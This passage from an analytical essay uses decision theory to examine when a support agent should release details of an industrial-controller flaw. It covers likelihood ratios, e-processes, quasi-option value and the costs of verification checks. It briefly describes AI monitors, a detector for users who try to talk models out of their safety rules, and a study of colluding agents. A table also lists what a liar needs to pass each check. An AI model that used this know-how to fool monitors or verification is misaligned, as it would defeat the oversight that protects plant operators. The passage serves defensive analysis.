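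The likelihood ratio for each new message should measure how much likelier a hostile requester is to send it than an honest one, given that both have already sent all the earlier messages. Wald's boundaries still limit errors when the ratios are calculated this way, because the argument for them doesn't require independence. However, the test is no longer guaranteed to need the fewest observations. *Change, dependence, and discovery* (Tartakovsky, Bartroff and colleagues, 2025) explains that the 1948 proof of that guarantee fails for dependent observations. In 1981 the statistician Tze Leung Lai showed that the test still comes close to optimal as the permitted error rates become very small, provided the average evidence per observation stabilizes quickly enough, but a chat of eight messages is far from that limit.

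Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, measured how well AI models handle repeated evidence. They built 2,976 puzzles, each with a hidden yes-or-no fact and two sources that gave three reports each. Every report was right 65% of the time. What varied was the dependence between reports from one source, from 0 (independent) to 1 (copies). Three agreeing reports from one source have the following correct weights, which the last column converts to likelihood ratios:

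| Dependence | Worth how many independent reports | Combined likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 6.4 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 2.9 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.9 |

At the support desk, a ratio of 2 reverses the decision. Three complaints about a requester could justify a refusal if they came from independent witnesses, but not if two were copies of the first.

The prompts stated exactly how dependent the reports were. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol weighed the reports almost perfectly. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, double counted almost completely, treating three copies as 2.9 independent reports. GPT-6 Luna made the opposite mistake and stayed too close to the prior.

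Shao and colleagues also tried a common remedy, telling the model to use only the earliest report from each source. This moved Haiku's answers closer to the correct ones when the reports were copies, and further away when the reports were independent. It also made both strong models worse on independent reports, because they followed the instruction and discarded good evidence. A holder is unlikely to know the dependence between a stranger's messages to one decimal place, so even a strong model would do worse at a real support desk than it did in the study.

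The damage from moderate dependence between observations may be tolerable. Morandi (2026), in *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, used Wald's test to decide when AI models debating a question should stop. After each round, another model scored how far the debaters agreed, and the test used that score as the next observation. In simulations with a 5% target for both error rates, the actual rates were about 1.5% when scores were independent, because the evidence overshot the stopping threshold, and about 7% when the correlation between successive rounds was 0.6. But these tests usually ended within three rounds, and double counting has more time to build up in a long conversation.

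### The likelihood ratios are guesses

The figure of 15% for hostile requesters who can supply the version number is invented, but a real support desk's estimate might not be much more reliable. If someone has posted photographs of the controller's screen online, perhaps 45% of attackers could supply it. The ratio then rises from 1/6 to 1/2, and the posterior after the free email account rises from 0.25% to 0.75%.

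Errors of this kind multiply. If each of the six ratios in the worked sequence is too favourable to the requester by a factor of 1.5, the final product is too low by a factor of 1.5^6, or about 11. The true product is then 0.89 instead of 0.078, and the agent has cleared someone after learning almost nothing about them. Errors in different directions partly cancel, but a holder that is too optimistic about its customers will probably err the same way each time.

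Measuring the ratios helps if the measurements come from the right population. *PsychoPass* (Ozmen and Majumdar, 2026) presents a detector for conversations in which a user tries to talk an AI model out of its safety rules. The detector tracks how a conversation moves through a numerical representation of its content. It was nearly perfect at first, largely because one of its inputs was the number of turns. Without that input, a smaller but consistent signal remained, and it appeared early in the conversation. A support desk that copied the first version would have treated conversation length as strong evidence, even though some honest operators send many messages because their pumps are complicated.

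Measurement can also show that a signal is worthless. Morandi calibrated the debate test on 40 questions from each of two benchmarks. On grade-school arithmetic, the agreement scores separated right answers from wrong ones well, and the debates stopped after 1.01 rounds on average. On multiple-choice questions about general knowledge, the average score was 0.93 when the models had settled on the right answer and 0.95 when they had settled on the wrong one. The likelihood ratios therefore stayed close to 1, and 99.5% of the debates reached the limit of eight rounds without a verdict. The test should behave this way when a signal carries no information, but a holder who had assumed without measuring that agreement indicates truth would have stopped early and felt confident.

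AI models seem to be getting better at updating their probabilities. Imran and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, found that larger and more capable language models update more consistently with Bayes' theorem, the rule behind multiplying odds by likelihood ratios. But a model can do the multiplication correctly with inaccurate likelihood ratios.

Dividing requesters into "hostile" and "honest" is also a simplification. Hostile requesters include bored teenagers and foreign intelligence services, and honest ones include journalists who know nothing about pumps. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) recommends Wald's test only for choosing between two hypotheses specified exactly in advance. When each group contains several types, the holder can average the probability of a signal over those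 types, but it must then also guess the proportion of each type.

### Tests that stay valid however often one looks

Many monitoring systems rerun an ordinary statistical test with a 5% false-alarm rate whenever a message comes in. That rate is correct only for a single test. Twenty independent tests would flag 64% of honest requesters at least once. Tests on one growing conversation share much of the same evidence, so the real figure would be lower, but still well above 5%.

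Betting avoids this problem. Imagine a gambler who starts with 1 coin and bets that the requester isn't honest. Suppose honest requesters give an odd answer to 20% of questions. A fair bet would then return 5 coins for each coin placed on "odd" and 1.25 for each coin placed on "ordinary". The gambler thinks hostile requesters give odd answers 60% of the time, so before each answer the gambler puts 60% of the money on "odd" and 40% on "ordinary".

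- After an odd answer, the money is multiplied by 0.60 × 5 = 3.
- After an ordinary answer, it is multiplied by 0.40 × 1.25 = 0.5.

These multipliers are the likelihood ratios, 60 ÷ 20 = 3 for an odd answer and 40 ÷ 80 = 0.5 for an ordinary one. If the answers are odd, ordinary, odd, odd and odd, the gambler has 3, 1.5, 4.5, 13.5 and 40.5 coins after each one.

If the requester is honest, the average multiplier is 0.20 × 3 + 0.80 × 0.5 = 1, so the gambler expects neither to gain nor to lose, whatever rule they use for when to quit. Suppose the gambler quits on reaching 20 coins. If that happened with more than 1 in 20 honest requesters, the gambler would finish with more than 1 coin on average, which is impossible in a fair game. So the chance of *ever* reaching 20 coins against an honest requester is at most 5%, however long the conversation runs and however often the gambler checks the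 total.

This is Ville's inequality, published by the mathematician Jean Ville in 1939. In general, the chance of ever reaching 1 ÷ α is at most α. The gambler's money is an example of an *e-process*, a running total that starts at 1, never goes negative, and averages no more than 1 at any stopping point if the hypothesis under test is true. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) points out that the bound holds regardless of when or why monitoring stops. A holder can therefore check after every message, stop because a shift ends, or continue because something feels wrong, without raising the false-alarm rate above α.

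Two of the earlier problems get smaller. First, the bound depends on how honest requesters behave, so a wrong guess about hostile ones only makes detection slower. This suits a support desk with thousands of honest conversations on file and very few hostile ones. Second, the answers don't have to be independent. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) uses a similar test, which requires only that the chance of a warning sign never exceed the reference rate, whatever came before. For the gambler, this means an honest requester must never have more than a 20% chance of giving an odd answer, even after several odd ones. This condition can also fail, because an honest operator using a translation app may give odd answers all afternoon.

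For a release, though, clearing a hostile requester does more harm than a false alarm. To limit the chance of that mistake, the holder has to swap the hypotheses and look for evidence against hostility. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026), a study of AI agents that secretly cooperate, gives the bound in both directions. In the reverse direction, the chance that a hostile requester ever brings Wald's product down to 0.105 is at most 10.5%, however many messages they send. An agent can therefore keep refused cases open without giving attackers unlimited chances. But this bound relies on knowing how hostile requesters behave, which the holder knows least about, and a requester who learns which answers count as honest can change their behaviour on purpose.

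### A test on AI agents

Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, applied these ideas to transcripts of AI agents at work. The hypothesis was that an agent would finish its task correctly. A second model, the verifier, scored each step as the agent worked. The aim was to stop failing runs early without stopping too many good ones. The team tested three agents on six sets of maths problems and general questions.

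The method first uses past runs with known outcomes to estimate how much more likely a failing run is than a successful one to produce each sequence of scores. It then records the highest value this estimated ratio reached in each of a separate set of successful runs. Finally, it sets the alarm level high enough that few successful runs would cross it. The last two steps are necessary because Ville's bound of 1 ÷ α holds only for exact ratios, and these are estimates.

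On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, Sadhuka and colleagues compared four ways of raising an alarm, with the permitted false-alarm rate set to 40%:

| Method | Failing runs caught | Successful runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's raw score | 84% | 60% |
| Estimated ratios with a variant of Ville's bound | 84% | 41% |
| Raw score with an alarm level set from past runs | 36% | 12% |
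| E-valuator | 78% | 31% |

The variant of Ville's bound exceeded the permitted rate only slightly here, but it also exceeded it on several other datasets. E-valuator stayed within the rate on all six. On a set of competition maths problems, stopping doubtful runs early kept 86% of the agent's original accuracy with 84% of the computation, which is a modest saving. The 40% setting is also very loose, since a support desk that turned away 31% of honest customers would soon have to change its method.

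Sadhuka and colleagues also show that accurate probabilities don't by themselves control the error rate. In their example, a verifier gives perfectly calibrated probabilities of success, and the user stops every run with a probability of 1% or less. Success is so rare in the example that this rule stops half of all the successful runs. Similarly, the pump controller's 1% threshold gives the best average result if the numbers are right, but it doesn't limit the share of honest operators who get a refusal.

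Sadhuka and colleagues suggest that the method could detect harmful runs early, but they didn't test this. Applying it to intent would be harder than applying it to maths answers, which someone can check, because a holder seldom finds out what a requester did with the information. The agents in the experiments also had no reason to mislead the verifier.

The method also needs a lot of data. With the settings in the experiments, a false-alarm limit of 5% requires at least 116 past conversations with requesters known to be honest, and a limit of 1% requires at least 765. With fewer, the method never raises an alarm. A busy support desk could collect enough of these conversations. But to keep the rate of releases to hostile requesters below 5%, it would need 116 conversations with people it knows were hostile. If 0.5% of requesters were hostile, collecting those would take about 23,000 requests,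 even if the desk eventually identified every attacker.

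## When it pays to wait

The holder can receive some evidence without asking any questions. Suppose an industry security group sends the pump manufacturer a list of hijacked plant accounts every Monday. The list flags 80% of hostile requesters and 5% of honest ones. A few days before the next list is due, someone requests the details of the flaw. The support agent can release them now, refuse, or hold the request until the list arrives.

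At the base rate of 0.5%, a release now is worth 5.00 on average and a refusal is worth 0. An agent that compares only those two will release. But if it waits and then releases only to people who aren't on the list, the average value before any cost of delay is

0.995 × 0.95 × 10 − 0.005 × 0.20 × 990 ≈ 8.46

The agent turns away one honest operator in 20 and in return avoids four fifths of the attacks.

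When one act is irreversible and the decision maker will learn more, waiting has a value that a one-time comparison leaves out. Economists call it *quasi-option value*. Arrow and Fisher established this general result for decisions about wild land in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and the economist Claude Henry published a similar one the same year.

### The two-period argument

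In *Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1989) derive the result for a tract of land that its owner can develop now, later or never. They assume that development is permanent, that its future benefits are uncertain, and that the owner will learn what those benefits are before the second period, whether or not any land has been developed.

The same steps work for a release. Let R be the average value of a release, given what the holder will know next period. The holder can't calculate R yet because it depends on a signal that hasn't arrived. Let E stand for the average over all possible signals.

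1. Releasing now is worth E[R]. Learning adds nothing, because the holder has no choice left to improve.
2. Holding back without learning anything is worth max(E[R], 0), since the holder will choose next period with today's information.
3. Holding back and learning is worth E[max(R, 0)], since the holder will see the signal and release only if R is positive.

The third value can't be smaller than the second, because a holder that sees the signal can always ignore it. The difference between them is the quasi-option value:

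E[max(R, 0)] − max(E[R], 0)

The value of learning before deciding is above zero whenever some possible signal would change the decision. The prospect of learning therefore makes holding back more attractive without changing the value of releasing now. Fisher and Hanemann point out that this is true even if the holder has no dislike of risk and is only maximising the average outcome.

For the pump flaw, about 5.4% of requesters will be on Monday's list. Being on it raises the posterior from 0.5% to 7.4%, where a release is worth −64. Being absent lowers it to 0.11%, where a release is worth 8.9. Waiting for the list has an expected value of 8.46, compared with 5.00 for releasing now, so the quasi-option value is 3.46. Perfect knowledge would be worth 9.95, or 4.95 more than releasing now, so the list provides about 70% of the maximum gain from information. At this base rate, a delay that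 loses more than 4.95 is not worthwhile, however good the evidence it brings.

Fisher and Hanemann illustrate the result with a partly hypothetical calculation about a mountain tract in Mexico where a perennial wild relative of corn grows. They put the expected future benefits of developing the land at $3.11 billion and those of preserving it at $0.76 billion. But breeders might still produce a valuable new crop from the plant, and that chance makes the option to preserve worth $0.33 billion. The owner should develop now only if development is worth at least $0.33 billion more than preservation in the current period.

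There is little evidence about how large quasi-option value is in real decisions. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to cost-benefit analysis, describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which it mattered much less than ordinary valuation questions, such as how much the forests are worth to people in other countries. But in a survey of only 158 people about water quality at an Iowa lake, the chance to learn for another year was worth more than 75% of what people would pay for the improvement. The Costa Rican result seems the better guide for a holder whose estimate of L could be wrong by a factor of ten, since improving that estimate would probably help more than waiting for Monday.

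### Three zones

Now suppose that each request the agent holds open costs 1, whatever the list turns out to show. This covers the extra days an honest operator spends unprotected and the staff time needed to return to the case. At a posterior of p, the three choices are worth

- release now: 10 − 1,000p
- wait: 0.95 × (1 − p) × 10 − 0.20 × p × 990 − 1 = 8.5 − 207.5p
- withhold: 0

Releasing now is better than waiting when

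10 − 1,000p > 8.5 − 207.5p, so p < 1.5 ÷ 792.5 ≈ 0.19%

and waiting is better than withholding when

8.5 − 207.5p > 0, so p < 8.5 ÷ 207.5 ≈ 4.1%

| Posterior | Release now | Wait | Withhold | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.0 | 8.3 | 0 | Release now |
| 0.5% | 5.0 | 7.5 | 0 | Wait |
| 1% | 0 | 6.4 | 0 | Wait |
| 2% | −10 | 4.4 | 0 | Wait |
| 5% | −40 | −1.9 | 0 | Withhold |

The 1% threshold for an agent that has to answer now is inside the waiting zone. Waiting helps most at that threshold, because releasing and refusing are equally good there and the agent has the most to gain from finding out which is right. When the agent can wait for Monday's list, the threshold for an immediate release is about a fifth of what it is when the agent has to answer now.

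Since a refusal is reversible, waiting differs from withholding only in that the agent takes a loss of 1 to keep the case open. At a posterior of 4.3%, the expected benefit of waiting for more information is smaller than that loss, so the agent should withhold the details and close the case. If it later happens to notice that the requester wasn't on the list, the posterior falls to 0.94% and the agent should release the details after all.

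As with the cost of asking a question, a higher cost of delay narrows the middle zone, which disappears at about 7.4.

The list might also fail to arrive. Attanasi and Montesano (2010), in *Testing Value vs Waiting Value in Environmental Decisions under Uncertainty*, extend Arrow and Fisher's result to information that comes only with some probability, q. If there is no list on Monday, the agent is back to a release worth 5, so waiting at the base rate is worth

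5 + 3.46q − 1

This is more than 5 only if q is above 29%. A holder that postpones a decision "until things are clearer" should be able to name what it expects to learn and roughly when. If it can't, it is probably accepting the harms of delay for no benefit.

### Only bad news counts

*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980), an early version of a paper published in 1983, reaches a similar result while trying to explain why business investment booms in some years and collapses in others. Its rule is that an investor who can't undo a project should commit now only if the cost of delay is greater than the probability that the next period's news will reveal a mistake, multiplied by the average size of the mistake.

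For the support desk, the news that would reveal a mistake is a name on the list:

5.375% × 64.4 ≈ 3.46

The figure of 3.46 is the quasi-option value again, calculated only from the bad outcome. It is more than the loss from delay, which is 1, so the agent should wait.

The 94.6% of requesters who will turn out not to be on the list get the details whether the agent releases now or on Monday, so their benefit cancels out of the comparison. If the details were worth 100 instead of 10 to every honest requester who isn't on the list, releasing now would be worth about 90.1 and waiting about 93.5, and the difference would still be 3.46. Maoz (2004), in *More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"*, gives the same explanation for an investor: the profits after good news arrives are collected under either policy, so only what happens before then can make one policy worth more than the other.

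Because of this, a project's average value is little help in deciding when to commit. Bernanke notes that it can be right to start a project with a small positive value immediately and to postpone one with an enormous value. Uncertainty is also no reason to postpone if nobody will resolve it soon.

The principle has two limits. First, the example held the delay cost at 1 while the benefit rose tenfold, but an operator with ten times as much to gain usually loses more from each day of delay, so good news also matters through the cost of waiting. Second, the principle applies only when the agent would otherwise release. When the agent would otherwise refuse, as at a posterior of 2%, only good news matters, because a flag changes nothing and the whole value of waiting comes from the chance that the requester is absent from the list.

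### Three values that are easy to confuse

Quasi-option value is closely related to the value of information, but Fisher and Hanemann show that they aren't the same. Quasi-option value is what learning adds *if the holder waits*, while the value of information is what learning adds when the holder makes the best choice, which may be to go ahead without it. If each delay meant a loss of 4, the agent should release now, and Monday's list would have no value to it. The quasi-option value would still be 3.46, because the list would add that much if the agent waited anyway. So quasi-option value is at least as large as the value of information.

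A third quantity comes from the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, who treat the right to invest as if it were a financial option. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, explains that their option value is the net gain from being able to postpone, compared with having to decide now or never. For the support desk, it is the better of releasing now and waiting, minus the better of releasing now and refusing for good:

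| Delay cost | Quasi-option value | Value of information | Dixit and Pindyck's option value | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.46 | 2.46 | 2.46 | Wait |
| 4 | 3.46 | 0 | 0 | Release now |

The last two values are equal here because learning is the only reason to postpone. They can differ when delay has other benefits, for example if a patch would make the release safer.

Traeger also identifies a tempting mistake. Releasing now is worth 5 and the quasi-option value is 3.46, so it might seem that the agent should release. But the agent doesn't lose the 5 by waiting, since it can still release on Monday. With a delay cost of 1, a release on Monday without having learned anything would be worth 4. Traeger calls this the simple option value, and the correct comparison adds it to the quasi-option value:

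3.46 + 4 = 7.46, which is more than 5

Dixit and Pindyck's version is easier to use as a rule. The holder should wait if the value is positive and return to the ordinary comparison if it is zero. Quasi-option value is more useful for explaining a decision, because it separates what the holder gains by learning from what it loses by delay.

### Learning continuously

A second list a week later, equally good and independent of the first, would have much the same effect as a second question. At the same cost, it would mainly raise the upper limit, from 4.1% to about 15%. As the intervals between lists shrink, the problem approaches one in which evidence arrives continuously.

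In *Investment timing under incomplete information*, Décamps, Mariotti and Villeneuve (2003) study an investor who can see what a project is worth at each moment but doesn't know its growth rate, which random fluctuations obscure. The investor gradually learns the rate by watching the value. The best rule is to invest when the value crosses a boundary that depends on the investor's current belief about growth. A more optimistic investor sets a higher boundary because they expect the project to be worth more later.

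Two investors can therefore look at the same project on the same day and correctly make different choices, because they have watched it for different lengths of time and believe different things about it. The investor also does better with an unknown growth rate than with a known rate equal to its average, because an investor who learns can respond to what the rate turns out to be. More random fluctuation doesn't always make the option more valuable, however, probably because it also slows the learning. (Villeneuve, Mariotti and Décamps (2009) later reported a mistake in the proof of one theorem in the published version.)

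*An Irreversible Investment Problem with Incomplete Information about Profitability* (Gierens and Neumann, 2025) models a decision closer to a release. The investor receives a stream of profits after investing, and the size of those profits depends on an unknown growth rate. Similarly, a requester's intent affects both the evidence the holder sees beforehand and the harm that follows. The investor should again act at a boundary that depends on belief, but here optimism lowers the boundary, because a fast-growing project is worth having sooner. Likewise, at the support desk, greater confidence that a requester is honest is a reason to stop waiting.

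If the growth rate has two possible values and Π is the probability of the higher one, each small change in belief in their model is

(difference between the rates ÷ size of the fluctuations) × Π × (1 − Π) × a random shock

The shock is zero on average. An investor who expected to be more optimistic tomorrow would have reason to be more optimistic today, and a holder who expected to be more suspicious tomorrow would likewise have reason to be more suspicious today. The formula also shows that beliefs near 0 or 1 change slowly. At 0.5%, Π × (1 − Π) is a fiftieth of its maximum. This slowness matters less for a holder with a threshold of 1%, because a very small change in belief is enough to cross it.

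### Exceptions to the rule

The two-period argument covers a choice between releasing everything and releasing nothing. It concludes that the prospect of learning favours the choice that keeps more options open, which economists call the irreversibility effect. This conclusion is less reliable when the decision maker also chooses how much to commit. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some of the conclusions need changing in that case, and Attanasi and Montesano list Alistair and David Ulph's work on global warming among the studies that found exceptions.

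The best-known exception is in Epstein's *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (1980). A person divides their wealth between spending and saving over three periods. Savings carried from the second period to the third earn an uncertain return, which the person learns something about at the start of the second. Saving in the first period keeps more options open, because money spent then is gone. The prospect of learning makes the person save more in that period if they don't mind spending unevenly over time, but less if they strongly prefer even spending. In the second case, they expect to manage their later money better once they know more, so they spend part of that gain in advance.

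Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, reply that real exceptions to the irreversibility effect are rarer than the literature suggests. Some earlier papers had treated the conditions they found for the effect as necessary, which would mean that it fails whenever they are not met. Narain and colleagues show that the conditions are only sufficient, giving an example where one fails and the effect still holds.

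They also reinterpret another of Epstein's examples, in which a firm must buy machines before it knows the price of its product but can hire workers afterwards. Depending on how easily workers can replace machines, the prospect of learning the price may lead the firm to buy fewer machines or more. Epstein saw this as a failure of the effect. Narain and colleagues instead measure flexibility by the range of output the firm can still choose. That range is wider with few machines if workers can easily replace them, and with many machines if they can't. On this measure, the prospect of learning the price always moves the firm towards flexibility.

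The reply works for the firm, but it makes the rule harder to apply. "Do less of whatever you can't undo" is simple advice, but to "keep the widest range of results open", a holder must work out which choice does that. Narain and colleagues also accept that the savings example is a real exception. In their simulations, it comes from the preference for even spending, not from a dislike of risk. They consider it a special case because an investment's benefits are normally just added up over time.

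These exceptions pose little risk to a holder with a single item, because it can only release or withhold the whole thing, but a holder deciding how much of a long document to release has more reason to be careful.

A more practical problem is that the news may be useful even after a release. Attanasi and Montesano write quasi-option value in its full form as a difference: the value of the information to someone who held back, minus its value to someone who went ahead. The second part is zero only if going ahead leaves nothing to decide. Suppose that a manufacturer that has already released the details finds the requester on Monday's list and warns other plants, which cuts the loss from an attack by 40%. Learning after a release is then worth

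0.005 × 0.80 × 396 ≈ 1.58

and the advantage of waiting falls from 3.46 to 1.88. With a delay cost of 1 the agent should still wait, but with a delay cost of 2 it should release now. Nobody can take back the information, but a holder that can limit the damage has less reason to delay.

### When delay does the damage

The OECD chapter describes climate policy as a decision in which both acting and waiting have irreversible consequences. Money spent on cutting emissions can't be recovered, which is a reason to wait for better science. But warming continues in the meantime, and some of its damage is permanent. Quasi-option value is therefore a reason to act now as well as a reason to wait, and a decision maker needs to weigh both.

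Disclosure decisions have the same problem when honest requesters need the information urgently. Suppose attackers are already using the pump flaw, and an honest operator who gets the details on Monday receives only half the benefit, because the pumps may have failed by then. Leaving out the separate delay cost of 1, waiting is now worth

0.995 × 0.95 × 5 − 0.005 × 0.20 × 990 ≈ 3.7

which is less than the 5 from releasing now. In this case the agent should release the details immediately, although it knows that Monday's list would catch most attackers.

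In extreme cases like that of the poisoned child, the information is useless by the time the evidence about intent arrives. So the holder has to use the threshold for an immediate decision, and would be wrong to appeal to quasi-option value as a reason to wait.

A holder can often avoid part of this loss by delaying only the dangerous part. The support agent could immediately send the protective advice from the earlier example (worth 7 to an honest operator, −20 if it goes to an attacker). It could then add the details of the flaw on Monday for requesters who aren't on the list. Even if the delay halves the extra benefit of the details from 3 to 1.5, this is worth

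(0.995 × 7 − 0.005 × 20) + (0.995 × 0.95 × 1.5 − 0.005 × 0.20 × 970) ≈ 7.3

That is better than releasing everything now (5), waiting in silence (3.7) or sending only the advice (6.9).

Holders probably underestimate the harm from delay more often than they overestimate it. A support desk hears about the attack that followed a release, but an operator whose pumps failed on Saturday may never mention the unanswered email. The zones are only as accurate as the estimate of harm from delay, and 995 of every 1,000 people who suffer that harm are honest.

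### Learning from a small irreversible step

So far, the evidence has arrived whether or not the holder acted. Sometimes it arrives only if the holder does something irreversible. An oil company can't discover what is under a piece of land by leaving the land alone, and the deeper it drills, the more it learns and the more it destroys. Attanasi and Montesano call the extra value of learning this way, beyond what waiting alone would provide, the *testing value*. (Evidence that the holder can buy without taking such a step, for example by checking a reference, is a separate matter.)

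In their model, the owner of a forest decides how much to preserve now and how much to preserve later. The probability of learning the forest's true value in between is

q + λ × (share of the forest destroyed)

where q is the chance of learning by waiting and λ measures how much destruction teaches. Suppose the forest is equally likely to be worth preserving, with a later gain of 1, or not, with a later loss of 2. Preserving it in the first period costs 0.1, q is 0 and λ is 1. An owner who could learn nothing would clear the whole forest, because the expected value of keeping it is negative. An owner who can learn by clearing should clear only 60%. The remaining 40% is worth keeping in case the news is good.

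The chance to learn by clearing land can lead the owner to clear less of it. This happens when preservation is so expensive that the owner would otherwise have cleared everything. When preservation is cheap and waiting also provides information, the owner instead clears some land that they would otherwise have left alone.

The value of testing rises with q when the alternative is to clear everything. When the alternative is to wait, it falls as q rises, because waiting already reveals some of what the test would show. Attanasi and Montesano write that testing value always rises with q, but their formulas imply this only in the first case.

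The support desk can show the same pattern. Suppose the agent first tells the requester which versions of the controller have the flaw. Half of hostile requesters then start scanning the internet for those versions, which the manufacturer can detect, and no honest requester does. The version numbers alone cost 20 if they go to an attacker. If waiting teaches nothing, then testing first and releasing the rest unless a scan appears is worth

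0.995 × 10 − 0.005 × 0.50 × 990 − 0.005 × 0.50 × 20 ≈ 7.4

before any delay cost, or 2.4 more than releasing everything now. If Monday's list is coming anyway, the test raises the value of waiting only from 8.46 to about 8.87, so its testing value falls to about 0.4.

This works only because the version numbers do little harm by themselves. Releasing the full details of the flaw to just one requester as a trial might be no safer than any other release, because a single attacker may be able to do all the damage. A forest owner who clears one hectare, by contrast, still has the rest of the forest. The test also assumes that hostile requesters act immediately on what they receive, but one who suspects a test can wait for the rest of the details.

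## Asking questions and checking claims

The support agent waited for Monday's list, but a holder that needs evidence can sometimes seek it out. The agent can also ask the requester a question, phone the plant, or hand the case to a colleague. All of these take time and burden honest people, so the agent should first work out how useful an answer would be.

### The value of a question

Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer published the standard formula in 1961, and Ronald Howard developed the idea in a 1966 paper. Let V(now) be the average result of the best act on present evidence, and V(answer) the average result of the best act after a particular answer. Then

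value of the question = average of V(answer) over all possible answers − V(now)

This leaves out the cost of asking. *Value of Information* (2017), which applies the formula to the design of research studies, subtracts that cost and calls the result the expected net benefit. A holder should ask only if the expected net benefit is above zero.

Suppose the support agent asks, "Do you run a plant?", and 99% of honest requesters and 95% of hostile ones say yes. (A few honest people work for contractors, and a few attackers haven't prepared a story.) A yes lowers the posterior from 0.5% to 0.48%, and the agent releases the details. A no raises it to 2.5%, and the agent refuses. On average this is worth

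0.995 × 0.99 × 10 − 0.005 × 0.95 × 990 ≈ 5.15

Releasing without asking is worth 5.00, so the question adds about 0.15. All of this gain comes from the 1% of requesters who say no, since everyone else would have received the details anyway. By the same method, the version number question adds 3.2. No question can add more than 4.95, the value of perfect knowledge.

A question is worthless if no answer would change what the holder does. Suppose a requester's posterior is already 30%. Learning the version number would move it to 7% or 78%, but the holder would refuse either way. Conversely, free evidence that might change the decision is always worth getting first, which is why the holder should wait for Monday's list. This is a basic theorem in the lecture slides *Sequential Decisions*.

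Whether an answer can change the act depends on the stakes as well as the evidence. The table shows the version number question at the base rate of 0.5%, with B fixed at 10 and different values of L:

| L | Best act without asking | Value of asking | Best choice if asking costs 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Release | 0 | Release |
| 990 | Release | 3.2 | Ask |
| 1,990 | Either | 7.5 | Ask |
| 5,000 | Withhold | 5.2 | Ask |
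| 20,000 | Withhold | 0 | Withhold |

In *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this pattern for AI agents that rely on stored facts. As the harm from a mistake grows, the best choice moves from going ahead, to checking, to declining without a check. Higher stakes don't always call for more checking, because if a check is imperfect and the stakes are high enough, even a pass leaves too much risk to go ahead, so the result can't change the decision.

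Questions that are worthless alone can be valuable together. At an L of 20,000, a correct version number lowers the posterior only to 0.08%, which is still above the 0.05% threshold. A correct answer to a second, independent question that is just as good would lower it to 0.014%, and the agent could release the details. The pair is worth 5.8, or about 3 after subtracting 1.5 for each question the agent asks. An agent that evaluates questions one at a time would miss this and refuse at once.

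### Answers that cost nothing to fake

The question about running a plant was worth 0.15 because 5% of hostile requesters gave the wrong answer, which they can easily avoid. Once 98% of them say yes, a no is only twice as likely from a hostile requester as from an honest one. The posterior after a no is then about 1%, where refusing is no better than releasing, so the question is worth nothing. If hostile requesters say yes exactly as often as honest ones, neither answer changes the posterior.

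Economists call a statement *cheap talk* if making it carries no penalty in itself, whether or not it is true. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of a company deciding which of two jobs to give an applicant named Sally. If able people enjoy the demanding job and less able people would hate it, Sally has no reason to lie about her ability, and the company can believe her. But if the demanding job pays more and Sally wants it either way, she will claim high ability whether or not she has it, and the company learns nothing from the claim.

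Between these extremes, talk can be partly informative. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) analysed a sender whose interests differ somewhat from the receiver's. In equilibrium, the sender in effect names only a range that contains the truth. Farrell and Rabin explain that this can work because a sender who wants to exaggerate slightly does better by telling the truth if the only available exaggerations are large.

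The pump controller is like the well-paid job because honest and hostile requesters both want the details and will say whatever gets them. In a standard case from Wolitzky's (2024) lecture notes, *Cheap Talk*, the sender always wants the same one of two acts, and no equilibrium is informative.

Farrell and Rabin note that people seem to lie less than game theory suggests they should, so asking a question, even without checking the answer, may catch some attackers who are careless or uncomfortable lying. It probably works worst against the attackers who matter most, since someone planning to take over pumps at several plants has presumably prepared answers for the support desk.

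### What a lie costs

An answer is useful evidence if it is harder for a liar to give than for an honest person. The table compares several checks at the base rate of 0.5%. It uses invented pass rates and leaves out costs. The agent refuses anyone who fails a check.

| Evidence | Honest who pass | Hostile who pass | Value | What a liar needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says they run a plant | 99% | 95% | 0.15 | Nothing |
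| Comes back after a three-day hold | 90% | 70% | 0.5 | Patience |
| Takes a call on the plant's published number | 80% | 10% | 2.5 | An accomplice or control of the phone line |
| Leaves a decoy alone for a week | 99.9% | 50% | 2.5 | Restraint |
| Satisfies a human reviewer | 90% | 20% | 3.0 | A story that survives follow-up questions |
| Supplies the version number | 90% | 15% | 3.2 | Access to a controller, or a photograph of one |
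| Belongs to a vetted organisation | 95% | 2% | 4.4 | A false organisation or a stolen account |

A stricter check can be the worse choice, especially when nearly everyone is honest. The phone call stops more attackers than the version number does, but it is less useful overall because it also turns away twice as many honest operators. An operator may be on a night shift, or the published number may lead to a switchboard where nobody knows them. If 2% of the people asking are attackers, the two checks are about equally good, and above that the phone call is better.

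A check is useful to the extent that it is harder for liars to pass than for honest people. An operator can read a version number off the screen in a minute, while an attacker may have to buy a controller to find it. A check that is equally hard for everyone selects the people who want the information most. Suppose an honest operator gains 10 from the details, an attacker expects to gain 200 in ransom, and filling out a long form takes effort equivalent to 12 on the same scale. The form would drive away every honest operator and keep every attacker.

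Stated reasons are still worth collecting if the agent can check them. Anyone can claim to work at the Hillside plant, but the agent can phone the plant to check. Giving a reason also commits the requester to details that later answers may contradict, although an AI model can now help a liar keep a long story consistent.

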